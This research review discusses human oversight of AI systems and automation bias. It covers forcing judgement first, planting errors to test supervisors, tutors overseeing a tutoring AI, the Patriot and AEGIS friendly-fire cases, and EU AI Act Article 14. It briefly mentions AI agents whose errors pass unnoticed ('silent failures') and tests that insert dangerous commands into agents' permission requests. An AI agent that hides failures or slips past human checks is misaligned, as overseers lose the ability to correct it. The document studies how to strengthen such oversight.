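People may be less likely to over-rely on an AI if they have to make up their own minds first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports this effect and calls the requirement a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people stop and think. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such features with 199 people in 2021. People who used them relied less on wrong advice than people who saw ordinary explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Companies may therefore find it hard to keep these features in their products.

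Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer can have a more serious side effect than annoyance. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Judging first made them more independent of the AI, which is not an improvement when the AI is accurate.

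A supervisor can't form their own judgment before seeing an AI agent's work without doing much of the task themselves. They could instead write down beforehand what they expect the agent to change, or decide how they will test the work. In the gym task from *Looks Fine to Me*, planning a test that included refunds would have exposed the mistake. This approach is promising for catching silent failures, but it needs its own trial.

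Explanations reduce these errors less reliably. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the task alone. So a coding agent may help its supervisor more by supplying a test to run than by describing how carefully it worked.

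More time may help too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found that time pressure strengthened the AI's influence on final judgements. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, but may have missed out on accurate advice as a result.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into scans of real bags and telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. These tests address people's tendency to miss rare targets. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, they found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards.

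People find more targets when targets appear more often, but much of this effect comes from a greater readiness to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. Planted errors could similarly make a supervisor reject more of an agent's good work, so a trial should measure both the errors caught and the good work rejected.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate the share of failures a supervisor catches. Ordinary work can't provide this estimate, because nobody counts the failures that everyone misses. But the estimate will be rough. A supervisor who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has probably been catching between 39% and 78% of errors like them. Real silent failures may be harder to spot, especially if whoever plants the errors can only think of familiar ones.

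Planted errors can also make the agent look worse than it is. If it fails on 2% of tasks and the company adds errors to another 3%, a supervisor who doesn't learn which were tests will think it fails on 5%. The company also has to make sure that no planted error takes effect if the supervisor approves it. Anthropic showed that such tests are possible with AI agents by replacing permission requests with dangerous commands, but it measured people's attention without trying to improve it.

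### Making the work less dull

A tired or bored supervisor may stop checking the AI carefully, whatever warnings they have read. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied eight university tutors who oversaw an AI for three months as it helped 159 students with statistics. Each week, the tutors had to read at least five of the students' conversations with the AI and comment on its behaviour. They found this repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference.

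In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. They also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers once used these comments to change the AI's instructions.

The tutors liked choosing conversations and sharing them with colleagues. In questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery than before. But they still couldn't tell whether their comments mattered, and all but one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before. They had the new features for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group. It examined the tutors' experience of the work, not whether they found more of the AI's mistakes.

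Letting tutors choose their conversations is popular but could make error detection worse. Tutors who pick the most interesting conversations will get an unrepresentative sample of the AI's mistakes and may never see those in the dull ones. Assigning some conversations at random and letting tutors choose the rest would preserve some of the variety and still give a fair estimate of the failure rate.

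The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about how the AI should behave. The researchers argue that an interface can reveal these disagreements but can't settle them, because someone has to decide what counts as an error. Until someone does, a company also can't measure how well its supervisors catch errors.

### Two missile systems

An organisation's rules can encourage people to trust or distrust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two air-defence systems with very similar automation, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify a threat and leave the decision to fire to a person, or fire on their own unless a person stops them.

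The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said its training favoured rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three coalition aircrew. In some of them, the system was not in automatic mode and a person had confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a person to approve each shot gave little protection when that person had learned to trust the system without question.

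The US Navy had several trained sailors identify each aircraft and taught them that their equipment could fail. Yet the crew of the USS *Vincennes* would have done better to trust their equipment in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

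Two sets of accidents can't show which approach is safer, since the systems served in different wars and the comparison doesn't include how often each was right. They do show that distrusting a machine isn't the same as being cautious, and that what people do when they doubt it can matter as much as whether they doubt it. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, but also said that if time was short and an aircraft did not respond correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

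Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations set standards for what users must understand, keep designs consistent and review their policies as the technology changes. These are sensible responses to the accidents, but the comparison doesn't test them.

### Giving supervisors the means to act

Passi and Singh argue that companies often make a person responsible for an agent without giving them the means to supervise it. For example, a pause button helps little if the supervisor can't tell when to use it. According to Passi and Singh, supervisors need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to intervene in time.

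They want the companies that build agents to offer clearer controls and show each user only the information that helps with their task, because a complete record of an agent's activity can overwhelm people. Companies that use agents should give supervisors time and training, and decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or require it to repeat a task. These companies should also secure the right to inspect the relevant records after an incident, so they don't depend on the seller's goodwill.

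These proposals address several of the errors. Access to records makes it easier to find the real cause of a failure, and real authority makes a supervisor less of a moral crumple zone. But they are based on observations of scientists at work, not on comparisons between organisations that did and didn't adopt them. Passi and Singh also note that detailed instructions can prevent some failures but may take so much effort that delegating is no longer worthwhile.

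### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

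None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive areas such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the clause only requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible and doesn't directly regulate the bias. This duty falls on the provider, although workload, training and management at the company using the system can also cause the bias. That company has a separate duty to choose competent people for oversight. Enforcement will be difficult because a court may need to know what the right decision would have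 been before it can find that someone relied too much on an AI. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to the latest research.

Vicente and Matute's results suggest that awareness alone won't achieve much. Automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act, so it contains no warning to supervisors about trusting an AI too little. A provider might respond to the clause with a message that makes people reject more outputs, whether right or wrong. The standards could discourage this by calling for providers to test their oversight measures on both right and wrong outputs, at the failure rate they expect in use.
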